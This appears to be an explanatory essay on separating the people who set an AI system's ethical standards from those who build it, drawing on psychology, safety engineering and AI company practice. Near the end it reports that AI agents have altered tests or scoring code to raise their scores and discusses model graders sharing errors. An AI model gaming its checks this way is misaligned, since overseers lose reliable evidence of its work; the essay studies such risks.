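# Separating the people who set an AI system's ethical standards from the engineers who build it

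## What the separation is and what it is meant to prevent

Separating ethical standard-setting from engineering means that one group decides, before development begins, how an AI system must and must not behave, and a different group builds it. The purpose is to stop the builders from adjusting the standard to fit what they have made. Hardly anyone has tested this arrangement directly on AI projects, so most of the evidence for and against it comes from psychology, scientific publishing, auditing and safety engineering.

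Suppose a company planning a customer-support chatbot writes down a requirement before training starts that the chatbot must direct users who mention a suicide plan to emergency help in at least 99% of test conversations. The builders run 1,000 such conversations, and the chatbot gets 940 right, or 94%. After reading the 60 failures, the builders argue that in many of them the user was quoting a song or making a bleak joke, which nobody would seriously call a suicide plan. If they remove 51 of the failures from the test as ambiguous, the chatbot has passed 940 of 949 conversations, or 99.05%, and can launch.

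The builders may be right. Test sets do contain bad items, and someone who has read the sixty failed transcripts closely knows things about them that the author of the requirement does not. But the builders looked for ambiguity only in the failures, not in the 940 passes, and a song lyric that the chatbot happened to answer with a helpline number is just as ambiguous. If ambiguous conversations were equally common in both groups and the builders removed them from both, the score would stay at about 94%. They may be more common among the failures, since a chatbot will tend to do worse on unclear cases, but nobody can find that out by reading only the failures.

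### Motivated reasoning and post-hoc rationalisation

The builders may be engaging in what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence or arguments so as to reach a conclusion one wants. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, a review of experiments in social psychology, Kunda (1990) distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is to find the right answer, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular answer. People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they usually give up the conclusion if they can't. But the goal biases which memories and rules they search for as they build that case. Because they don't notice this bias, they keep an "illusion of objectivity".

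The chatbot's builders fit the description well. They give reasons that an outsider could check one conversation at a time, and each reason may be valid. Nobody on the team proposes ignoring the 99% or falsifying a transcript.

Kunda takes a rival explanation seriously because critics in the 1970s had used it to reinterpret the whole literature. People may reach self-serving conclusions simply because those conclusions look more plausible given what they already believe, even if their wishes play no part. A builder who has watched the chatbot handle thousands of conversations well has ordinary grounds for doubting a test that it fails. The two explanations point to somewhat different remedies. If the builder's wishes are the problem, it should help to give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from the launch. But if the problem is what the builder has come to expect, a disinterested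 person who has seen the same demonstrations and had the same training could make the same mistake.

Post-hoc rationalisation is making up reasons for a choice or result after reaching it for other reasons. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2020) describes a person who acts, then invents the beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, and often comes to hold them. In one experiment Cushman cites, people thought a horse more likely to win after they had bet on it. If the company had fixed the chatbot's launch date a month before the test, and the memo about ambiguous conversations was written afterwards to support that date, the memo would be a rationalisation even if its writers believed it.

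Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, argue that looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion is a fault only when something that is no evidence for it, such as self-interest, steers the search. They propose asking whether the person would have kept the conclusion if these particular reasons had failed, and whether the person would have found the reasons good enough without a preference for the conclusion. For the chatbot team, the first question is whether they would accept the 94% if a clinician ruled all 60 conversations clear, or would move on to saying that 94% beats most human support staff. The second is whether they would accept the ambiguity argument from a competitor. These questions identify symptoms of rationalization rather than define it, since even a thoroughly biased person sometimes finds a good argument. Nobody outside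 the team can answer them with much confidence, which is a reason to change the procedure rather than try to judge the builders' state of mind.

Cushman himself thinks that rationalisation is useful on average. Habits, instincts and social norms carry information that people have never reasoned out, and when people invent reasons for what they did out of habit, they turn some of that information into beliefs they can use. An experienced engineer's unexplained sense that a test is wrong could be such information. But the benefit depends on the act having come from something well adapted to the problem, and a launch date that a sales department picked to suit the quarter doesn't reflect any unstated knowledge about suicide. Cushman grants that when the act was a plain error, rationalising it spreads the error into people's beliefs.

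### What a vague standard allows

According to Kunda, people who want to reach a particular conclusion are constrained only by the need to make a presentable case for it, and a vague standard makes that easier. If the company had written only that the chatbot must respond appropriately to users at risk, the builders could have called a 94% result appropriate without excluding any conversations.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 experiment on university admissions by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner. Participants rated applicants who had either high test scores and a middling school record or the reverse, then ranked how much each criterion ought to count. Those who had earlier scored high on a measure of racial prejudice tended to give more weight to whichever criterion the Black applicant was weak on. Because nobody had fixed the weights in advance, they could choose them after seeing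 the applicants and still appear to be judging on merit. The reported comparison is between more and less prejudiced people, not between loose and fixed criteria, so it does not show how much a tighter standard would have restrained them.

An exact number does not settle the matter either, because the builders got around the 99% requirement by how they read the words "mentions a suicide plan". *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) suggests three possible forms for a machine's ethical requirements: formal rules, a set of example scenarios, or a statistical limit over a large set of test cases. The chatbot's requirement is a statistical limit, so any doubt about which cases belong in the set is also a doubt about whether the limit has been met. An advance standard is a requirement written down before anyone knows the results it will be used to judge. To work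 here, it would have to specify the test conversations as well as the percentage, and name the person who decides whether a doubtful conversation counts.

### Standard-setters, builders and assessors

The separation involves three roles. Standard-setters decide what behaviour a system must show or avoid. Builders design, train and ship the system. Assessors judge whether the finished system meets the standard.

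A company that hires an outside auditor has separated its assessors from its builders, but the builders may still have written the standard. NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) defines an audit as an independent examination of a product or process against specifications, contracts or other criteria. The auditor applies criteria that have already been set. If the chatbot's builders reword the requirement to cover only unambiguous mentions of a suicide plan, even a perfectly honest auditor will count 940 out of 949 and sign off.

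NASA calls the party that specifies the requirements the acquirer. This is usually the agency itself, which also accepts the finished software. Such a customer is a natural standard-setter because it is affected when the software fails. A company that trains a model for the general public has no single customer in that position and must find its standard-setters elsewhere. Charisi and colleagues consider several possible standard-setters, including regulators and standards bodies, designers who add stricter codes of their own, and users who enter their own preferences. One of their examples is the German transport ministry, which had announced that it would set basic ethical rules for the designers of driverless cars, including a ban on classifying people by age or size. They add that regulation and verification can be separate jobs, so such a ministry need not test the cars itself.

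In practice the roles overlap. NASA's *SWE-141*, a page of the agency's software engineering handbook, calls for independent assessors to examine whether the requirements themselves are valid, starting no later than the review of the system's requirements. Unlike an auditor who first sees the finished chatbot, an assessor who starts that early can object to a weak standard before anyone builds to it.

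### Two claims, one about timing and one about people

The case for separation is that an organisation should set its standards before it knows the results, and that people without a stake in the results should set them. Either claim could be true without the other, and the outcome for the chatbot is different under each combination.

| | Builders set the standard | People with no stake in the launch set the standard |
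|---|---|---|
| **Before anyone knows the results** | The builders cannot fit the requirement to a score of 94%. They do know roughly what their methods can reach, and may write 90% to be safe. | A separate group writes 99%, chooses the test conversations and names who rules on doubtful ones. At 94% the chatbot fails. |
| **After the results are in** | The builders see 94%, strike 51 failures as ambiguous and report 99.05%. | A separate panel sees 94% and decides whether that will do. It gains nothing from a launch, but it knows that a strict answer will stop a finished product. |

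Some of the support for the timing claim comes from experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which Kunda reviews. People who expected to have to justify their judgements to others showed less bias if they learned of this before seeing the information, but not if they learned of it after seeing the information and before judging. These experiments are only loosely parallel to setting standards in advance. Tetlock's participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, and they were told early that they would have to explain themselves but were not given a threshold. In a later experiment, the warning made people more likely to let irrelevant details sway their predictions.

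As for the claim about people, lacking a stake is different from having ethical training. Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that philosophical expertise doesn't protect people against rationalisation and may make them better at it. On that view, an ethicist whose bonus depends on the launch would be a poor choice to set the standards. Proposals differ in which claim they stress. Ethical test-driven development, for instance, adopts the programmers' practice of writing the test before the code.

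### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Software engineers have worked out in some detail what makes one group independent of another. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers covers the checking of software in its standard 1012, and an annex to the 2004 edition describes three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005). That edition has since been replaced, most recently by IEEE (2025), but NASA's handbook uses the same three headings. These documents all concern assessors, so the chatbot examples below extend the terms by applying them to the people who set standards.

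Technical independence means separate methods and judgement. IEEE requires checkers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem, and use their own test tools or first check any they share with the developers. The chatbot's standard-setters would have to work out for themselves, perhaps with clinicians, what a suicide plan sounds like in conversation, rather than borrow the builders' list of trigger phrases. The aim is to catch errors that people close to the work overlook. NASA's checking programme reports that problems in Space Shuttle and Space Station software came to light well into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both. The programme supplies independent checks, however, so it has an interest in showing that they are needed.

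Managerial independence means that the checkers belong to a different organisation from the developers, choose what to examine and when, and can send their findings to the programme's management without the developers' permission. At the chatbot company, the standard-setters would not report to the executive who has promised the launch.

Financial independence means having a separate budget that the developers cannot divert or cut. An office can easily be managerially independent without it. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from an early-1990s review of Space Shuttle software, describes a safety office at the Johnson Space Center that reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme. But the Shuttle programme office provided part of its money, so the committee counted it as managerially independent and financially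 dependent.

IEEE grades five arrangements by how much technical, managerial and financial independence they give the checkers. The classical form keeps all three in full, and regulations generally require it where an error could kill people. The modified form weakens managerial independence, because the checkers report to the contractor that runs the whole project. The integrated form weakens technical independence, because the checkers work side by side with the developers. In the internal form, the developer's own company does the checking with other staff. This compromises all three kinds of independence, because colleagues share assumptions, exert peer pressure and control the budget. In the embedded form, the checkers sit inside the development organisation and attend the same reviews, which leaves very little independence of any kind. An in-house group of standard-setters at an AI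 company would resemble the internal form at best.

Separation also causes delays. Air Force representatives told the National Academies committee that the further the checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Setting standards before development begins doesn't avoid this problem, because disputes can still come up at the end, as the chatbot's 60 disputed conversations did. Someone has to rule on them before the launch can go ahead, and the builders can answer fastest.

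### How written standards enter the making of an AI model

Companies that train large AI models put their standards into two kinds of document. One is the model specification, a written account of how the company's AI model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Staff can use it to write example answers for training, and they or another AI model can use it to grade the new model's answers, so it can shape behaviour well before any final test. A rule about directing suicidal users to emergency help would belong in a model specification.

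A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. The company tests a new model for those capabilities during development or before release, and a model that crosses a threshold in the policy is not supposed to proceed until the matching safeguards are in place. The company that writes the policy also trains the model.

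## The arguments for and against setting standards first and separately

### Writing the tests before the code

In *Ethical Test Driven Development* (2020), Highstead, West and colleagues make the most direct proposal for splitting the work this way. They start from test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a test before writing the code that has to pass it. The test fails at first, so the programmer adds enough code to pass it, tidies the code and writes another test. Each time, the code must also pass all the earlier tests.

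Usually the same programmer writes the tests and the code. Highstead and colleagues have philosophers write the tests instead. The philosophers start from what Roderick Firth called an ideal observer in 1952, an imagined judge who knows all the facts and reasons consistently. They turn this judge's principles into specific tests and store them in a component called the Oracle. The programmers can see only the tests and must work out what each one requires of the machine.

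Programmers, in turn, ask the philosophers about tests that are too vague to build to, and the philosophers check the results for harm that no test covered. Highstead and colleagues cite Nick Bostrom's example of a paper-clip-making AI that could pass any test of paper-clip production while treating humanity as raw material. They therefore reject what software engineers call the waterfall method, in which the philosophers would finish their principles and then hand them to the engineers. They argue that abstract principles probably won't cover every case and don't specify how to implement them in a machine that has to act in the world.

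They demonstrate the process on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Their program controls the switch, and they expanded it as follows.

| Who is on the tracks | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person on the main track | Nothing, because it has no code yet | The tram kills the person, so the test fails |
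| One person on the main track | Always diverts the tram | Pass |
| One person on the side track | Always diverts the tram | The tram kills the person, so the test fails |
| One person on either track | Checks which track has someone on it and sends the tram down the other | Pass |
| Five people on the main track, one on the side track | Compares the numbers and sends the tram towards fewer people | Pass |

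By the end the program minimises deaths and passes every test. But in another version of the problem, the only way to save the five is to push a fat man off a bridge into the tram's path. This would also kill one person to save five, but most people think it is wrong. Highstead and colleagues admit that this case would break their program and that they would need new tests based on other values. So programmers who see only the tests can write a program that passes them all by following a rule the philosophers would reject, and the philosophers will find out only if they look at what the program does.

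The demonstration shows that tests can guide code in a very small world. It doesn't show that separating people changes how they behave, since the paper mentions no group of philosophers working apart from the programmers. Highstead and colleagues propose the split because ethicists and engineers find it hard to use each other's work, not as a cure for bias. The idea that the same split would have restrained the chatbot's builders is an inference.

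Machine learning adds a difficulty that the trolley program doesn't have. If the builders can see the 1,000 test conversations, they can train the chatbot on them, and it may then do well on those but badly on new ones. The standard-setters would have to give the builders the requirement and some examples, and withhold the test conversations until the end.

Highstead and colleagues do not specify which ethical principles go into the Oracle, so a company could fill it with bad ones. They suggest opening oracles to inspection. If each entry also carried a date, an inspector could see whether anyone had changed a test after the system failed it.

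People other than philosophers could also write the tests. In *Test-Driven Ethics for Machine Learning*, an opinion article, Berente and colleagues propose developing the tests through deliberation among the people with an interest in the system. These include developers, managers, shareholders, customers and users, and also marginalised groups, so that the powerful don't dominate. In each round of development, the organisation would write several tests for each ethical principle and discuss the results with these people. After release, it would audit the system and look for requirements it had missed.

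They ask for several tests because a principle such as fairness can be measured in several ways, and the measures can conflict. Suppose a lender can predict perfectly who will repay, and that 80% of applicants in one group would repay and 50% in another. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group. Equalized odds requires the two groups to have the same approval rate among people who would repay, and the same approval rate among people who wouldn't. If the lender approves exactly those who would repay, it satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity.

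In Highstead and colleagues' process, programmers revise the code when it fails a test. Berente and colleagues treat mixed results as something to discuss, and they expect goals to shift over time, for example from demographic parity to equalized odds. Such a shift might be right, but a lender that had just failed on demographic parity would also have a strong interest in making it. Wider deliberation helps because applicants from the disadvantaged group could object, but Berente and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of time and coordination. They report no trial of their procedure.

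### What an organisation gains by fixing the measure early

A simple calculation shows how much the freedom to choose a measure afterwards can matter. Suppose the chatbot is unsafe, and that the company could reasonably judge it by any of six measures:

- the share of all test conversations it handles correctly
- the share it handles correctly once someone has removed the ambiguous ones
- the average rating that clinicians give its replies
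- its performance compared with human support staff
- the share of conversations in which it gives the helpline number at any point
- the number of complaints during a pilot.

Suppose also that it has a probability of 0.3 of passing each one. The figures are invented for illustration.

If the company commits to one measure beforehand, the unsafe chatbot passes with probability 0.3. If the builders can see all six results before choosing a measure, they can pick one the chatbot passes unless it fails all six. Assuming the results are independent, it fails all six with probability 0.7^6, or about 0.12, so the builders can find a pass with probability of about 0.88.

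Real measures of the same chatbot are rarely independent. A chatbot that does badly on all test conversations will probably do badly on the unambiguous ones too, so having both measures adds little to the builders' chance of finding a pass. If all six measures always gave the same result, being free to choose among them wouldn't help, and the probability would stay at 30%. Suppose instead that half the time a common cause makes all six results the same, and half the time they are independent. The probability is then 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.88, or about 59%. Doing well on one measure can also make a chatbot more likely to do badly on another. A chatbot that hardly ever gives out the helpline number will do well on a measure that penalises false alarms and badly on one that penalises missed warnings. With enough trade-offs of this kind, the probability of at least one pass can go above 88%.

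Fixing a single measure also has a drawback, because a safe chatbot will sometimes fail it. Suppose a safe chatbot passes each measure with probability 0.9, and the results are again independent. Four possible rules then give these probabilities of a pass.

| Rule | Unsafe chatbot passes | Safe chatbot passes |
|---|---|---|
| One measure, fixed in advance | 30% | 90% |
| Any one of the six, chosen afterwards | 88% | Over 99.9% |
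| All six, fixed in advance | 0.07% | 53% |
| At least four of the six, fixed in advance | 7% | 98% |

Suppose half the chatbots that reach testing are safe. Of those that pass a single measure fixed in advance, 75% are safe. If the measure is chosen freely instead, the figure is 53%, barely above the 50% expected with no test. If chatbots must pass four out of six measures, it is 93%. The company can therefore use several tests for each principle, as Berente and colleagues want, and still have a strict standard, as long as someone writes down beforehand how the results will be combined. Correlation between the measures would weaken this rule too, since six measures that always agree are no better than one.

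All of this supports setting the measure early, whoever sets it. But if the builders set it, they may already know that this chatbot gives the helpline number in almost every long conversation, and may propose that as the measure. The chatbot's probability of passing is then far above 0.3.

### Standards that change during the work

Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation*, argue that nobody can finish a specification before implementation begins, because implementation leads to changes in the specification. Sometimes the available technology forces a change. For example, a specification may set no limit on the size of a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first one removed. If the programmers store the stack in an array of fixed size, it can hold only so many items. At other times the implementation suggests an improvement.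 Programmers who need a search command for a text editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, find that it can handle wild cards, and add wild cards to the specification.

The chatbot's builders might discover that it can't reliably distinguish teenagers from adults, which would make a separate rule for teenagers unworkable. They might also find that it can identify a user's country, in which case the standard could require a local helpline number.

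*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar among people who grade language models' answers. Shankar and colleagues built a tool that suggests grading criteria, asks the user to mark a sample of answers as good or bad, and then selects the automatic checks that agree best with those marks. Nine industry practitioners tried it on a task adapted from a real product. They needed criteria to grade the answers, but grading helped them work out their criteria. Some kept refining their criteria as they graded and even changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and conclude that people can't completely settle their criteria before they have judged some answers.

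The study had only nine participants. They were judging how well a model did an ordinary task, and no launch depended on the result, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for the changes. But the participants wrote the criteria and graded the answers themselves, so the study can't show whether a separate group would have needed to revise as much. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the finding with another tool that derives scoring criteria from examples. It argues that such criteria aren't enough until someone has combined them into rules that account for every input, so the process still ends in a written standard.

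Criteria may drift without improving. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked experts and lay people in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for a model's answers. These people and five language models each wrote some criteria after reading only the question put to the model, and more after reading its answer. The criteria became more alike in the second stage, because both people and models wrote about features explicitly present in the answer. Experts often wrote theirs from the question alone, and these tended to be about factual accuracy and preventing misconceptions. Szymanski and colleagues see this as a reason to bring experts in before anyone has seen an answer. They warn that language models left to write the criteria alone may fit them to a flawed answer.

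People who write a standard without seeing any output will miss things, but seeing the output may lead them to accept too much of it. One solution is to let the standard-setters study an earlier chatbot or a pilot version, revise the requirement as often as they like, and finalize it before the final test, so that it is still an advance standard. The intertwining argument also doesn't settle who should make the changes. When the builders find a requirement unworkable, they can take it to the standard-setters, as the programmers do in Highstead and colleagues' process.

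### Tidy histories

If a standard changes several times during a project, the final document may not show it. Parnas and Clements argue in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), which is about software design in general, that no system has ever followed strictly from a statement of its requirements. The people who commission software don't know exactly what they want. Designers learn many of the details only as they build, and then have to backtrack. Designers also arrive with favourite ideas they want to try.

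Parnas and Clements advise designers to follow the ideal process as closely as they can, then produce the documents they would have produced if they had followed it completely. When a change makes a design document out of date, that document and the later ones must be "faked to look as if the change had been the original design". They compare this to mathematics, where people publish a polished proof and leave out the muddled way they found it. Readers of software documents want to understand the program and don't need to know how its designers arrived at it.

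A design can be compared to a proof, which is valid however its author found it, but the comparison fails for a pass mark. If the company's final document says that the chatbot needs 90%, and the chatbot scored 94%, a reader needs to know whether someone chose 90% before or after seeing the score. If the company updates the document to show only the final standard, a pass mark chosen after the test will look as if it was set in advance.

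Part of the answer comes from Parnas and Clements, who record every design alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that people can later find out why the designers did what they did. They also want the requirements document to mark where information is still missing. The chatbot's standard could list as undecided whether song lyrics count as mentioning a suicide plan. A company would also have to add dates and keep the old versions.

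They also strongly favour writing requirements first, partly to stop programmers from making decisions about requirements by accident while designing the program. Their evidence is one requirements document, which Parnas helped to write, for the software of the A-7E aircraft. Years later, the organisation that tested the software was still using the document to choose tests. Their view of who should write requirements gives less support to separation. They say that users would ideally do it but rarely can, so the developers have to write a draft and ask the users' representatives to approve it. This is risky for an ethical standard, because whoever writes the draft decides what the others will discuss.

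### Ethics as someone else's job

Supporters of embedded ethics, which places ethicists inside the development team throughout a project, think that separation itself does harm. Tigard (2025), in *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics*, criticizes companies for hiring outside consultants, writing lofty principles, or asking ethicists to review a finished product. A participant in a seminar at Northeastern University told him and his colleagues that this lets everyone else ignore ethics "because that's your job".

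Embedded ethicists stay with a team for months, learn its goals, and help its members notice ethical problems for themselves. Tigard says this leads to better decisions and gives companies a competitive advantage. He works in the field he is promoting, and he bases the claim on his own experience and the seminar. He doesn't compare teams with and without an embedded ethicist.

The objection is still serious for Highstead and colleagues' process, which depends on programmers asking the philosophers about whatever the tests leave unclear. A programmer who has learned to leave ethics to the philosophers may never notice there is something to ask. For example, the builders might follow the rule about suicide plans exactly but say nothing when they see the chatbot encouraging a user to stop eating.

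But an embedded ethicist is badly placed to hold a team to a standard. Tigard describes telling developers that he was there to help, not to police them, and it would be hard to keep their trust if he could also stop the launch. IEEE's grading of independent checkers puts those inside the development organisation at the bottom. A company could have both an embedded ethicist, who helps the builders spot problems and meet the standard, and a separate group that decides what the standard is, as long as nobody does both jobs. The ethicist could then tell the group about problems it hadn't thought of.

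Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, go further and argue that ethics can't be separated from software engineering at all. They reviewed 33 philosophy papers about AI agents and considered what the papers imply for teams that use such agents to write code. Many ethical choices look like technical details. For example, an agent that adds a feature to a program also decides how long to keep people's data, whether to write personal information to a log, and whether the new screen will work with a blind person's screen reader. A developer may then approve the code without anyone having made these choices deliberately.

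No group of standard-setters could list all such choices in advance, because they would have to write most of the program themselves. This limits what a separate standard can cover, but it isn't a reason to avoid setting foreseeable requirements in advance, such as the one about suicide plans. Some of Cheong and colleagues' recommendations are forms of separation. They want teams to name the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a human, and to have the agent list every choice its instructions didn't settle. That list could go to the standard-setters as well as to the developer who reviews the code.

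Cheong and colleagues also advise reviewers to check whether an agent has changed the tests. They cite a 2025 report by the research organisation METR that leading AI models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. If an agent can do this, passing the tests is weaker evidence that its code is good. Cheong and colleagues suggest giving the test files a named human owner and recording who approved each change. When an AI agent does part of the building, keeping it away from the tests is the same precaution as keeping the builders away from the standard. The philosophy papers were mostly about other kinds of agent, and Cheong and colleagues say that nobody has tried their recommendations with software teams.

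### Telling honest revision from rationalisation

Some standards will have to change, so outsiders need a way to judge whether a particular change is an honest correction or an excuse. Three untested checks, first proposed here and based on the arguments above, may help. They rely mostly on records that a company could keep, unlike Schwitzgebel and Ellis's questions about what a person would have thought in other circumstances.

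A change to a standard is easier to trust if it rests on something nobody could have known when the standard was written, or if someone raised the point in writing before the results came in. Anyone could have foreseen that some users would quote songs, but the chatbot's builders brought this up only after the chatbot had failed. That counts against them, though not conclusively, because the practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study also overlooked things until they had seen some answers.

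If a team revises a standard five times and every revision makes it easier to pass, something is probably wrong. The pattern isn't proof, because people investigate failures and so notice requirements that are too strict, while one that is too lax may go unnoticed. A better check is to apply the new rule to every case, including those the system passed. Suppose a chatbot must pass 99% of 1,000 test conversations but passes only 940, and its builders want to exclude ambiguous conversations, which they say are more common among the failures. The company could ask a reviewer who doesn't know which conversations the chatbot passed to pick out the ambiguous ones from all 1,000. If the reviewer removes 30 of the 60 failures and 94 of the 940 passes, the chatbot has passed 846 of the remaining 876, or 96.6%. The builders were right that ambiguous conversations are more common among the failures,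 but the chatbot still falls short of 99%.

The builders will usually be the first to see that a requirement doesn't work, and they should be free to say so. Someone else should decide whether to change it, and should put their name and the date on the decision. This is weaker protection if that person shares the builders' training and assumptions. It also depends on what information the person gets. In Swartout and Balzer's example of the stack, the programmers have a good new reason to ask for a fixed limit, and the change also saves them work. The customer might be happy with a limit of 1,000 items, or might prefer to pay for a linked list, which can keep growing, but can't make that choice without knowing that the linked list is possible.

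## Who writes and checks behaviour rules at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish the rules they want their AI models to follow. Employees write those rules, and some of the writers work in or alongside the groups that train the models. Both companies have asked outsiders for comments, but neither has let an outsider decide the rules. In autumn 2026, both also agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company.

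### How OpenAI writes its Model Spec

OpenAI released its model specification, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it several times. The Spec ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build products on the model, and from users. It contains hard rules that only OpenAI can change and many defaults that developers or users can override. It uses short examples to show where the boundaries lie. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it violates the Spec if it first asks the user to justify the business ethically.

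Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the company's Model Spec, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from research, engineering, product, safety, policy, legal and communications have commented on it. A broad group from several departments, whose members OpenAI doesn't name, approves the final version. OpenAI reasons that nobody can keep in mind all of a model's behaviour, the training process and the effects on the world, so more reviewers will catch more mistakes. That is a good reason to consult the people who build the models, but OpenAI also lets them help write the standard.

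OpenAI usually aims for the Spec to describe how its models should behave zero to three months ahead. With a three-month lead, the Spec sets a standard for whatever the builders train next, but with no lead it describes what they have already made. OpenAI also wants the text to stay close to what its models already do or what it has concrete plans to make them do soon, which ties the standard to what the builders think they can deliver. If the company with the customer-support chatbot worked this way, it might set its requirement at 94% because its builders expected to reach 94% by the summer.

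Sometimes training accidentally teaches a model to do something that conflicts with the Spec. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by changing either the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec can be reasonable. For example, the Spec once included advice to show working before answering a hard calculation, and newer models learn to do that without the advice. But OpenAI doesn't explain how it chooses between the two, and rewriting a sentence takes much less work than retraining a model.

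The main protection against a convenient rewrite of the Spec is that it is public. OpenAI argues that publishing the rules constrains people who want to change them, because they have to make each change explicit. A reader who compares two versions can see that a rule has become weaker. To judge whether the change was a correction or an excuse, the reader would also need to know which test results the company had at the time.

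OpenAI has also published a set of test scenarios that cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible. Newer models do better on them. OpenAI attributes most of this to real improvement and a small part to judging older models by more recent rules, some of which it wrote after training those models. It could remove the second effect by also scoring each model against the version of the Spec that applied when the model's training began.

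### Where OpenAI's rule-writers and safety staff report

OpenAI's Model Behavior team spoke publicly about the Model Spec when the company released a much longer version in early 2025. The news site TechYes quoted one member, Laurentia Romaniuk, as saying that the team wanted to bring its internal discussions to the public. In September of that year, OpenAI moved the team into Post Training, the larger group that improves a model after its initial training. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the move to TechCrunch, whose article *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality* said that the team would report to Max Schwarzer, the head of Post Training, and that its founding leader, Joanne Jang, was leaving the team to start another project at OpenAI.

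Other departments must still approve the Spec, so Schwarzer didn't gain sole control of it. But people who help decide how a model should behave now report to the person responsible for making it behave that way, so they have little managerial independence.

OpenAI made a similar change to its safety teams in July 2026. They now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, who wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Earlier involvement has advantages, but the change also makes safety staff less separate from the people they may need to object to.

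There was more disagreement about the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), but described a similar arrangement to the one the newspaper had reported, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself. All of them report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, who reports to Glaese. The Next Web also gives the case for such an arrangement. Colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget about them, while an expert who sits with the engineers is harder to ignore.

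### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, has fewer authors than the Model Spec, and Anthropic names them. Amanda Askell, who leads work on the character of the company's model, Claude, wrote most of the text. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, and Chris Olah drafted much of the discussion of what kind of thing Claude is. Jared Kaplan worked with Askell on how Claude would learn to follow the document. Anthropic separately acknowledges the staff who train Claude on the constitution, so writing and training are partly different jobs. The jobs aren't independent, because the authors planned the training and everyone works for the same company.

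Anthropic uses the text throughout training, both in supervised learning, where a model learns from example answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own answers (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*). Late in 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce an earlier version, a long document about the model's values, and Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on it (Willison 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Zac and Drake, who work at Anthropic, write in a post also titled *Claude's new constitution* that the January text keeps almost all of that document and is more than twice as long.

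Anthropic had a written standard while it was training Opus 4.5, but it published the full text only after releasing the model. Outsiders had no dated copy from before the training, so they couldn't check whether anyone had adjusted the text to fit the results.

Joe Carlsmith, speaking for himself at Yale Law School in March 2026, gave another reason why the text may change. A company can train a model on one wording of its constitution, see what happens and try another. This isn't suspicious if the aim is to teach the model better. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the customer-support chatbot case. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even where this didn't serve the user, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person it's talking to. An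 author who saw that happen would be right to soften the wording.

The same wording also serves as the standard, so when the author softens it to improve the training, the author also lowers the standard. A company could avoid this problem by keeping two documents, one that it rewrites freely to teach the model and another that specifies what the finished model must do in the final test. The chatbot's builders could then remove "always recommend professional help" from the training text, and the chatbot would still have to meet the 99% requirement.

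Claude models commented on drafts of the constitution and wrote first versions of some passages. Carlsmith says that Claude also uses the constitution to help create training data for later models. If the constitution tells Claude to be ethical, the meaning of "ethical" in practice depends largely on how Claude interprets the word when it produces that data. A model that misunderstands the word could pass the misunderstanding on to its successor, and if Anthropic used another Claude model to grade the successor, the grader might share it. Separating the human authors from the human trainers wouldn't remove this correlated error, a mistake that two supposedly independent groups tend to make together.

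The constitution would also be hard to use as a pass-or-fail standard. Askell and colleagues generally prefer to give Claude good judgement instead of strict rules. They grant that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that relying on judgement makes Claude somewhat less predictable. They absolutely prohibit a few things, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but otherwise mostly ask Claude to weigh several considerations. Carlsmith admits that in many cases a reader can't tell from the text what Claude will do. OpenAI tries to write rules specific enough that two readers would usually agree on whether an answer breaks them, which leaves less room to reinterpret the rules after a bad result.

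Relying on judgement may still produce a better model. Carlsmith thinks strict rules can make a model worse because they capture less than the model already understands about human morality. But writing the standard first doesn't help much if nobody can tell whether a model has met it. The chatbot company could train its model on a text that relies on judgement and test it against a numerical standard.

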